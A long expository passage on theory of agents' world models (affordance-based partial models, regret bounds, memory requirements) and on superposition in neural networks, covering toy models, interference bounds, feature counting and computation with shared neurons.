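A robot arm can attempt far more actions than are useful. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the guarantee of an accurate model to actions that reliably have the effect the agent intends. These actions are whole routines, such as picking up an orange block.

- An intent specifies, for each state, the probability distribution over courses of events that an action is meant to produce.
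- An action satisfies its intent to degree ζ if the intended distribution and the true one differ by at most ζ, on a distance measure that the user chooses.
- The affordances are the pairs of states and actions in which the action satisfies its intent.

If the robot's hand is next to a block, the routine for picking it up leaves the block in the gripper, so this pair of hand position and routine is an affordance. Pairing the same routine with a hand position across the room does not give an affordance, because the gripper closes on nothing.

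The theorem assumes that the agent's regret exceeds ζ with a probability of at most δ on any task up to a given depth. Its behaviour then determines a model of every affordance, with a typical error of

½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))),

where n is the number of attempts in each bet. For ζ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, this is 0.055, and much larger errors are exponentially unlikely. The theorem guarantees nothing about other pairs. The robot may have no idea what happens when it reaches for a distant block, as long as none of its tasks depends on that.

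The exponential part assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, an assumption that real agents would often violate. Suppose the robot believes the door opens 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent. With 1,000 pushes, it takes the wrong bet for every r from 600 to 699. That is only 10 percent of the possible bets, but its model is wrong by 0.1. If failures were independent, an error that large would be almost impossible at the same failure rate. One false belief causes a run of related failures, so a low failure rate is weaker evidence of an accurate model than the formula suggests.

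A partial model also saves computation. A five-step task with 20 possible actions at each step has 3.2 million action sequences to search. If only four actions are relevant at each step, 1,024 sequences remain. But if the task needs an action that the partial model leaves out, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues guard against this by occasionally trying other actions.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. In both conditions, a language model predicted the results of actions. In the partial condition, the language model first predicted which actions were possible, and the search covered only those.

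| Task | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, steps to finish | not finished after 10 | 5 |
| 5 blocks, average reward | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 blocks, average reward | −0.84 | 0.21 |

With three blocks, a list of the true affordances cut the number of steps further, to 2. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, a wrong list of affordances made the search fail badly. These averages come from four runs each, and the results for seven blocks varied a lot. The experiment shows the benefit of using a model selectively, but it isn't evidence about which parts of the world a network stores, because the same language model made the predictions in both conditions.

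### One transition at a time

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a single failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent could maintain that rate as goals get deeper. Repetition can turn any shortfall into almost certain failure. For example, if an agent succeeds in fetching a key 95 percent as often as the best possible agent, it will succeed in fetching it 14 times in a row less than half as often, and 90 times in a row less than 1 percent as often.

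The formal result covers deterministic agents that have no memory and choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. The proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition exactly as it handles the single errand. But an agent with no memory fails much sooner. It never completes even a depth-2 goal such as pressing a button and later pulling a lever from the same spot, because it takes the same action every time it stands there.

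Lu and colleagues then look for guarantees about one transition at a time. They use goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on one transition probability and nothing else. The bets are also slightly different. The agent chooses between exactly r openings of the door and exactly r + 1. If its failure rate on these bets is δ, and δ is below one half, the error for that transition is at most

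1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where n is again the number of attempts. For small δ, this is O(1/n) + O(δ): one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and another that is proportional to δ and does not shrink at all. The table compares the two bounds for the door, with δ = 0.05.

| Pushes | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.062 |
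| 100 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Lu and colleagues give the better bound up to about 1,500 pushes. After that it stops improving, because neighbouring counts become almost equally likely and an agent can confuse them with little effect on its performance. Even with 100 pushes, the chance of exactly 69 openings is 8.4 percent and the chance of exactly 70 is 8.7 percent.

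The local result's main advantage is that an agent can satisfy it despite failing everywhere else. To find where it applies, Lu and colleagues use an algorithm that certifies a transition if the true probability is consistent with the agent's bets. The algorithm therefore needs the true probability or a good estimate of it. In their experiments, certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, but this was almost inevitable because the algorithm had used the true probabilities to select them.

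A more useful demonstration used a maze with 625 states. When the key and the door were at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to use a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. In the smaller grid world, the agents' models were accurate only in places because the agents had learned from a limited number of random steps. As with MuZero, limited capacity was not the cause.

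Outside the certified transitions, failure reveals little about what the agent believes. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. At least one transition probability in that world must differ from the true one by more than

(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n).

Here γ is the agent's minimum shortfall in the real world, δ is the shortfall allowed in the invented one, V is the best possible chance of success, and n is the maximum depth. If γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1, V is 0.9 and n is 10, the difference is at least 0.019. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent would therefore attribute a false model to it, although the agent might have an accurate model and plan badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows at uncertified transitions, so the theorem does not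 show that its model is wrong there.

### Distinctions with a clear margin

Goals can also leave an agent free to ignore small differences in probability. Nayebi considers bets on whether an event will happen and assumes only that the agent's average regret is low. If the event has probability p, its margin m is the distance between p and one half. An agent that takes the wrong side with probability w has a regret of

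w · 4m / (1 + 2m),

measured as a share of the best possible chance of success. The next table shows how often an agent could be wrong if its regret were 2 percent and all its bets had the same margin.

| Probability of the event | Regret if always wrong | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 89% | 2% of bets |
| 0.60 | 33% | 6% of bets |
| 0.51 | 4% | 51% of bets |

When an event has a probability of 0.51, the agent could toss a coin every time and still have low regret. Low regret therefore guarantees good predictions only on tests where one outcome is clearly more likely than the other.

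Nayebi derives a similar result for memory. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent after one kind of morning and 20 percent after another. An agent that stores both as the same state must bet the same way after each, which gives it an average regret of 37.5 percent. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish the two kinds of morning if they come up often enough. As in the umbrella example, it can merge two kinds of morning without adding regret if the same bet is better after both.

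We can recover the probabilities themselves from an agent's bets at many different odds, but not from bets at even odds alone, even if the agent is optimal. This is also why Wentworth's repaired theorem needed a rich set of games. With ten evenly spaced odds and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1 percent, that limit rises to 0.15.

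Whole environments can also differ in ways the agent can't see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) shows when an agent has to remember which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A nearly optimal agent must arrive at the junction with different memories in the two buildings. If the exit is on the left in both, the agent can forget which building it is in, even if the rest of the floor plan differs.

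The requirement depends on how many points a wrong turn loses and how often agents reach the junction. For example, suppose every good agent reaches the junction at least 80 percent of the time, a wrong turn loses 10 points, and discounting for the delay multiplies that loss by at least 0.9. The theorem then applies to agents that score within 3.6 points of the best possible score in both buildings. Yamin and colleagues prove separately that if the memory is good enough to estimate values for a suitable set of extra goals, it also determines how the environment responds to each action.

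Nayebi adds that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, provided that neither stores more than the clear distinctions require. If their memories are large enough for regret to vanish, this is a strong reason to expect different systems to have similar world models. When memory is too small, equally good systems can store different things, as in the example of the two coin tosses and the one-bit memory.

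### From performance to capacity

These theorems relax the performance required of the agent, through the depth of its goals, its failure rate or the margin of its bets. None of them limits its capacity, whether measured by its memory or by the number of bits in its weights, so a very large network that performs badly on some goals satisfies the conditions as well as a small one does. By contrast, *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) treats memory size as a variable, and points out that a model with too little memory can rank a worse action above a better one.

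Counting bits connects performance with capacity. Suppose a world has ten states and four actions, and each action in each state can lead to two next states. That gives 40 state-action pairs, each with one free probability. If each probability can independently be any of 16 evenly spaced values, specifying one takes 4 bits, and specifying the whole world takes 160.

Suppose an agent makes the best choice in every bet of the kind Lu and colleagues use, with 16 attempts per bet. Their bound implies that its choices determine each probability to within 1/34. That error is less than half the gap between levels, so the choices identify the exact world out of 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities. An agent whose weights hold only 80 bits about the world can behave in at most 2⁸⁰ different ways, so in some possible worlds it must miss the best choice in at least one bet.

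The count proves that such an agent must lose some information, but not which information. It could store 20 of the probabilities at full precision and nothing about the other 20, store all 40 at four levels instead of 16, or do something in between. The table gives the expected sum of squared errors, with one level as the unit of error, when half of the probabilities matter more than the rest.

| Use of 80 bits | All count equally | Favoured half counts 10 times | Favoured half counts 100 times |
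|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits for each of the 40 | 50 | 275 | 2,525 |
| 3 bits for each favoured one, 1 for each of the rest | 110 | 155 | 605 |
| 4 bits for each favoured one, 0 for the rest | 425 | 425 | 425 |

The blurred model is best if all the probabilities matter equally. The model in pieces is best only if the favoured half matters more than 64 times as much as the other half, because the first bit used to store a neglected probability removes far more error than the fourth bit used to store a favoured one. Under squared error, we should therefore expect complete gaps only for transitions that the task hardly ever uses.

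A different distortion measure can reverse this, even when all the probabilities matter equally. Suppose the agent scores a point for each probability that it gets exactly right and nothing for a near miss. With the model in pieces, it scores 21.25 on average, 20 from memory and the rest from guesses. With the blurred model, it can narrow each probability to four levels but has to guess among them, so it scores 10 on average.

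Easier tasks may not need all 80 bits. To bet at even odds on the next state, the agent only needs to know which of the two possible next states is more likely for each pair, which takes 40 bits. If the actions share a pattern, such as the same probability of slipping everywhere, the complete model takes only 4 bits.

An agent with few goals may not need a model. For one fixed reward, it can store the best of the four actions in each of the ten states, which takes 20 bits. Its 80 bits could hold optimal policies for four rewards, without separately storing any probabilities. With eight rewards, the policies would take 160 bits, as much as the complete model.

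## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

A network is limited by the width of its layers as well as by the bits in its weights, because a later layer can easily separate two quantities only if they lie along different directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

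A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activation space. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions:

1. Each feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with another feature's direction, meaning that the two are not perpendicular.
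2. One decoder can read back all the features from the activations, explaining nearly all of the variance of each.

The first condition separates superposition from a mere rotation of the axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for French text and one for dogs. If we rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the layer has lost no information. Neurons with mixed responses can also arise by accident, so they don't prove that a layer is too narrow. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights attached several features to one neuron, even in layers wide enough to give every feature its own.

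### Two features on one dial

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. For example, a dial's needle could move one unit to the right when the doorbell rings and one unit to the left when the telephone rings. In a given minute, each rings with probability p, independently of the other. If f₁ and f₂ are 1 when the doorbell and the telephone ring, respectively, and 0 otherwise, the needle's position is h = f₁ − f₂. The two features' directions are antipodal, meaning exactly opposite.

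A needle pointing right can mean the doorbell, left the telephone, and the middle neither. A network can read the dial this way with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(h) gives the doorbell and ReLU(−h) gives the telephone. The reading is wrong only when both ring, because the needle then stays in the middle and the network misses both. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Using the dial for the doorbell alone and always reporting that the telephone is silent has an expected squared error of p.

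If the doorbell and the telephone each ring in 5 percent of minutes, sharing the dial gives an average error of 0.005, while reserving it for the doorbell gives 0.05. The errors are equal when p, the fraction of minutes in which each rings, is 1/2. However, the reserved dial's decoder could do better by outputting the telephone's average, p, instead of zero. That lowers its error to p(1 − p), so this way of sharing has the lower error only when p is below one third.

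The ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 95 percent at p = 0.05. A linear decoder, which can only scale the needle's position and add a constant, never explains more than half. Its best estimate for the doorbell is p + h/2, which at p = 0.05 gives 0.55 when only the doorbell rings, 0.05 when the needle is in the middle, and −0.45 when only the telephone rings. A researcher who tested this dial with linear regression might wrongly conclude that it stored both features badly.

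A more powerful decoder could identify all four cases from a different dial, on which the doorbell moves the needle one unit to the right and the telephone moves it two, giving positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. But a single ReLU step cannot read the doorbell from this dial, because the doorbell is ringing at positions 1 and 3 and silent at 0 and 2. The number of features that fit in a given width therefore depends on the decoder. Even one dimension can hold any number of on-off features if the activation is precise enough and the decoder can do enough computation.

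### The toy model

Training can find such codes without help, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses n features into a layer of width m and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b holds one bias, an adjustable constant, for each feature. The network only has to copy its input, which is easier than computing new features from overlapping ones.

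In their first example, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

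In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31 and the others −0.81. If one feature is active at full strength, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. The last four readings are interference. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones but also lowers the true reading to 0.69. The network can lengthen its directions to bring the full-strength reading back to 1, but any feature weaker than 0.31 still gives a reading of zero.

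Filtering also fails when too many features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features stored as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, ReLU recovers it exactly. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, which is also the layer's state for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

To measure how features divide up a layer, Scherlis and colleagues defined the capacity of feature i as

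Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is its direction. The capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. The sum over all features cannot exceed the width m, so Cᵢ works like a share of a dimension. It describes only geometry, and Shi and colleagues point out that it implies nothing about how accurately a decoder can read the feature.

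Scherlis and colleagues also worked out the best allocation in a simplified model with a quadratic loss. It follows the marginal-value rule. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share. Sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's values have a kurtosis above 3, meaning they are usually close to the average but occasionally far from it. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is active on fewer than about 21 percent of inputs.

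### How interference adds up

For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the total squared overlap is at least

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m,

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j. The proof uses the table of all overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are not zero. Their squares add up to the least when all m are equal to n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting n for the self-overlaps leaves the bound. The pentagon reaches it exactly, at 7.5.

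When n is much larger than m, the average squared overlap is therefore at least about 1/m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03. Suppose 50 features are active at full strength and we measure an inactive one along its own direction. The 50 contributions usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.03 × √50 = 0.21. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, which is more than the signal from an active feature.

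For k active features, interference is around √(k/m) in a typical case and k/√m in the worst case. Keeping it below a fixed level requires a width m proportional to k in the typical case and to k² in the worst case.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on the width a layer needs if one fixed linear readout must recover every possible combination of k active features, out of n, to within a set error. A width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary however the features are arranged. The lower bound holds even if the network reads a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Using different directions can help, because two overlapping features in a plane can be read perfectly if each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. But in a layer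 that is too narrow, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes strongly. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least k features interfere strongly with some other feature, all with the same sign, and an input that activates k of these together makes that feature's reading wrong. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely changes the result.

Sparse decoding needs far less width, of order k log(n/k). It searches for a small set of active features that would together produce the observed activations, rather than measuring each feature separately. Once the decoder has attributed part of the activation vector to one feature, that part no longer counts as evidence for others. The logarithm of the number of possible sets of k features is about k log(n/k), so the required width grows roughly in proportion to the information needed to identify the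 active features.

A linear readout also needs much less width if it may fail on rare combinations. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proved that with random directions and no added noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) is enough to read any given set of k active features to within ε, with at most a δ probability of failure. The table applies this formula to a million features, with an error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, and compares the result with the width at which the same kind of argument covers every set at once.

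| Active features | Width sufficient for a given set | Width sufficient for every set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 26,000 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 103,000 |

Training usually minimises average error, so the first column is a better guide to what a network can store. But it may understate what a network can use. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle carry out sparse decoding over several steps. If they do, they could use features that a linear probe would miss.

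### Which features a narrow network drops

A layer too narrow for its features could recover all of them badly or drop some. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 features and varied its width. The features were equally important and equally frequent, and an average of 50 were active at a time.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups. Some had directions of almost zero length, so the network ignored them, while the rest had directions of substantial and nearly equal length. As the width increased, the network represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all 10,000. The biases also split into two groups in narrow networks and merged into one at the critical width. Even the narrow networks used superposition, since they represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features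 per dimension peaked around the critical width.

A network can represent some features and drop other, identical ones because interference grows with the number of features represented. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, roughly the feature's average squared value. Representing it adds interference, both to that feature and to every feature already stored. In Guo and colleagues' approximation for sparse features, the error on each represented feature is proportional to r/m, where r is the number of represented features, so each further feature adds more error than the last. In a narrow network, r is still well below 10,000 when representing one more feature starts to add more error than dropping it.

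The critical width is of order E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this is about 265, times a constant that depends on how much the features vary in strength. The formula has the same form as the width for sparse decoding. The loss behaves differently on the two sides:

| | Well below the critical width | Well above it |
|---|---|---|
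| Main source of error | dropped features | interference |
| Loss when the width doubles | falls slightly | roughly halves |
| Loss when twice as many features are active | roughly doubles | roughly quadruples |

The agent with 80 bits for 40 equally important probabilities minimized squared error by storing them all coarsely. The best narrow network instead stores some features well and drops the rest, even though its error is also squared and its features are also equally important. This is because each new direction in a crowded layer interferes with the features already stored there, whereas the agent could store one probability coarsely without disturbing the others.

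In this experiment, a narrow network keeps an arbitrary subset of the features. The task treats all features alike, so the subset depends only on the random starting weights and training samples. If the network keeps half of the features, the number of equally good subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Knowing the task and the network's width is enough to predict how many features it will store, but not which ones. The example of two fair coin tosses had the same problem on a smaller scale, with twelve equally good ways to use one bit.

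Differences in frequency remove much of this arbitrariness. Guo and colleagues also trained networks on features whose frequency declined gradually with rank. In one setting, the most common feature was only about six times as frequent as the rarest. Narrow networks tended to represent the frequent features, and the rare ones were added last as the width increased. Frequent features also received a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference. Uneven frequencies reduced the loss but raised the critical width, because the rarest features are worth representing only when interference is low.

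These results come from one small architecture and mostly independent features. Guo and colleagues mention one parallel in language models, from work by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that followed the same formula, the loss stopped at a floor that Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features.

### Features that occur together

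Features of real text are correlated. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so if the directions for these two features overlap, interference from "December" makes the reading of "Christmas" more accurate on average. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The toy model was trained on Wikipedia text, using the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. In a network of width 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with. The contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a passage that listed every month did not falsely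 indicate "Christmas".

None of the months' directions was perpendicular to the others, yet a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance. A linear decoder could not do this for the doorbell and telephone, which were independent. Correlated features vary mainly along a few combined directions, so a layer that stores those combinations can reconstruct the individual features from them. The gardener's log saved space in the same way, by recording the common movement of two temperatures.

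Storing combinations of correlated features helps most in narrow layers. With twelve artificial features correlated in a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the circle, those with six to ten used antipodal pairs, and those with twelve gave every feature its own perpendicular direction. In the text experiment, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800. Clear clusters returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty is larger for a network that filters out interference, because each of the n features needs a direction of length close to 1 and the squared lengths add up to about n. For a network that stores m combinations, they add up to only m.

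A network partly infers a feature stored in this way from the other features present. The network read the word "Beatles" very poorly when it appeared alone, but context helped in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. The band members' surnames provided evidence for the word, and ReLU with a negative bias removed most false positives when similar words appeared without it. Such a network should do worse on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July". Its representation is a coarse version of the ideal one, in that it blurs together words that often appear together.

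A circle or a map can appear in a network's activations without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the United States. The data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map. It had stored two quantities for each city, corresponding to its coordinates, because the task required them.

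### Width and the loss of language models

The difference between dropping features and blurring them may help explain why larger language models make better predictions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how loss falls with width in the toy model when some features are more frequent than others. They used weight decay to control how many features the network represented.

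With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/m^(α−1) in the ideal case, where m is the network's width. At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent.

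When Liu and colleagues instead pulled the length of every direction towards 1, the network represented all the features with overlaps. The loss then fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap falls as 1/m. It fell faster only when frequencies declined very steeply. Frequent features still had an advantage. Roughly m²/2 of them had long, nearly perpendicular directions, while the rarer ones had shorter directions that overlapped more.

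Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked at the last layer of weights, which has one direction per token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width cut it by about 47 percent. Token frequencies in these models have an α close to 1, and at that value the loss of a network that dropped rare tokens would fall much more slowly with width.

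This is good evidence that these models give nearly every token a direction, but weaker evidence that overlap causes the improvement. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from processing in the layers could shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that a matching exponent does not establish the mechanism. Tokens are also unusually easy features to count, and a model could have a direction for every token and still drop many rarer or more abstract features.

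### Counting features in a trained network

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained network, so measuring superposition there requires an estimate. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, as Levinson did with Gemma-2-9B. They calculate each direction's share of the total activation over many inputs, and define the effective number of features as

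F = e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares, calculated with natural logarithms.

Four directions with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one direction has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as lossy compression. In toy models with known features, the estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

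F is more useful for comparisons than as a literal count of features. It depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, which can split one feature into several. It also does not directly test whether a decoder can read each feature accurately, because it measures how evenly the network uses its directions.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause errors. If attackers can exploit interference, adversarial training, which includes such inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, the effect depended on the network's spare capacity, measured by its width relative to the difficulty of the task. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two when there were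 two classes to distinguish, and reduced it by up to 60 percent when there were ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.

Bereska and colleagues could not explain some exceptions, in which moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training then reduced it below the starting point. But the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. It also means that the number of features in a layer depends on the training method as well as the width. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number by up to half, perhaps because the network had to store each remaining feature in several places.

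Some tasks do not allow superposition. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When the width fell below that number, the networks lost features instead of packing them more tightly, and their performance eventually collapsed. This is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, so features that shared dimensions would constantly interfere with each other.

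## Whether trained networks compute with shared neurons

The toy model of superposition only has to reproduce its input, but in a world model, stored information affects an action only if later layers can compute with it. Suppose a household robot has stored the features "it is raining" and "there is washing on the line". To act on them, it needs a third feature, "the washing is getting wet", which is active only when the first two are. Interference that does little harm when a decoder reads features one at a time might corrupt a calculation that combines them.

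Elhage and colleagues found early evidence that trained networks can compute with shared neurons. They trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, with more inputs than neurons. Computing each absolute value separately would take two ReLUs per input, one for positive values and one for negative. According to Shi and colleagues, the trained network shared neurons instead. When an input raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

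### Storing is cheap and computing is not

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) works out how many neurons such sharing can save. It studies networks that compute many logical ANDs at once. Each network has d input features, each on or off, with at most two on at a time. It also has d outputs, each of which is the AND of a particular pair of inputs. The weights determine which pair goes with which output.

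The lower bound comes from counting. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying the pair for one output takes 39 bits, and specifying the pairs for a million outputs takes 39 million bits. Networks that compute different lists of ANDs must have different weights, so the weights must hold at least 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 4.9 million weights, enough to connect 2,200 neurons to another 2,200. In general, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to d log d, and the width at least in proportion to the square root of d log d.

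Storing the features takes only about log d dimensions. The table compares the two widths. The storage width comes from Vompa's formula, with two active features, an error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure.

| Features | Width sufficient to store them | Width necessary to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 420 | 86,000 |

When the number of features grows a thousandfold, the width needed for storage grows by about a third, while the width needed for computation grows 39-fold. Storage needs little extra width because there are many nearly perpendicular directions, and any feature can use any of them. Computation needs more because the network's weights have to record which features go together.

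The bound applies to a family of tasks, not to any single one, because it assumes one architecture that can compute every possible list of pairs by changing only the weights. A specialised network could be much smaller if the pairs follow a simple rule, such as each feature with the next one. The bound on width also assumes a fixed number of layers, since a deeper network can hold more weights at the same width, and a fixed number of bits per weight. It also assumes that the outputs come in a set order, and Adler and Shavit's bound is weaker if any order is allowed.

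The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on fewer than half of the test inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that these test inputs are the pairs on the list. A list of a million pairs contains only one in 500,000 of all possible pairs, so a network that always outputs zero would be right on almost all possible pairs.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of its d inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To read the AND of a given pair, one averages the neurons that connect to both. According to Shi and colleagues, if each input arrives on a separate line, the width has to grow only as the eighth power of log d, although the number of outputs grows as d². This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because the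 weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The construction isn't much use at realistic sizes, since for a million inputs the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion.

Adler and Shavit built networks whose width, of order √d log d, is close to their own bound. In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one pair. Each output has a random set of neurons, and each input in its pair, when on, adds 1 to every neuron in that set. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

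These sets overlap, which causes interference. Suppose "the washing is getting wet" has 20 neurons and shares two of them with "the bath is filling", which requires that the tap is on and the plug is in. If it is raining and the tap is on, the two shared neurons each receive 2 and wrongly output 1. The next layer averages over all 20 neurons, which gives 0.1, and a threshold at one half removes the error. For inputs that belong to many pairs, the full construction uses a different code, closer to that of Hänni and colleagues. The construction's output is exact, so many such layers can be stacked without errors building up.

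A network could therefore reach its limit on computation long before its limit on storage. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers that models are likely to face strong pressure to fit their computation into as few neurons as possible. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks do this by sharing neurons.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Hänni and colleagues proved that even a wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable to someone who knows the weights. Being able to read the right answers from a trained layer is therefore not enough to show that the network learned to compute them with shared neurons. For this reason, researchers have looked for tasks small enough that they can work out what each neuron contributes.

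In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed an example of a trained network that computes with shared neurons. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and receives 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time, and it has to output the ReLU of each. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the obvious solution computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50. Their network had a lower loss than this solution, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

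Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. (Stefan Heimersheim was an author of both papers, so this was partly self-criticism.) The inputs reached the network as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlapped slightly. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carried the overlaps through to the end. Shi and colleagues explain that this made the task equivalent to computing

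ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small overlaps. The network could beat the obvious solution by fitting part of Mx, without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even for a network that had first trained with the overlaps. Their curves came from single training runs, and they did not fully explain how the network used the mixture.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so a large advantage could come only from shared neurons. The network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the average fourth power of the error.

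An example with invented numbers shows why the loss matters. Suppose one input is 1 and the others are 0. If a network ignores half of the functions, its error is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest. Suppose a network that shares its neurons has an error of 0.2 on the active function and 0.1 on each of 55 others.

| Solution | Expected sum of squared errors | Expected sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
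| Ignore half of the functions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share neurons among all of them | 0.59 | 0.007 |

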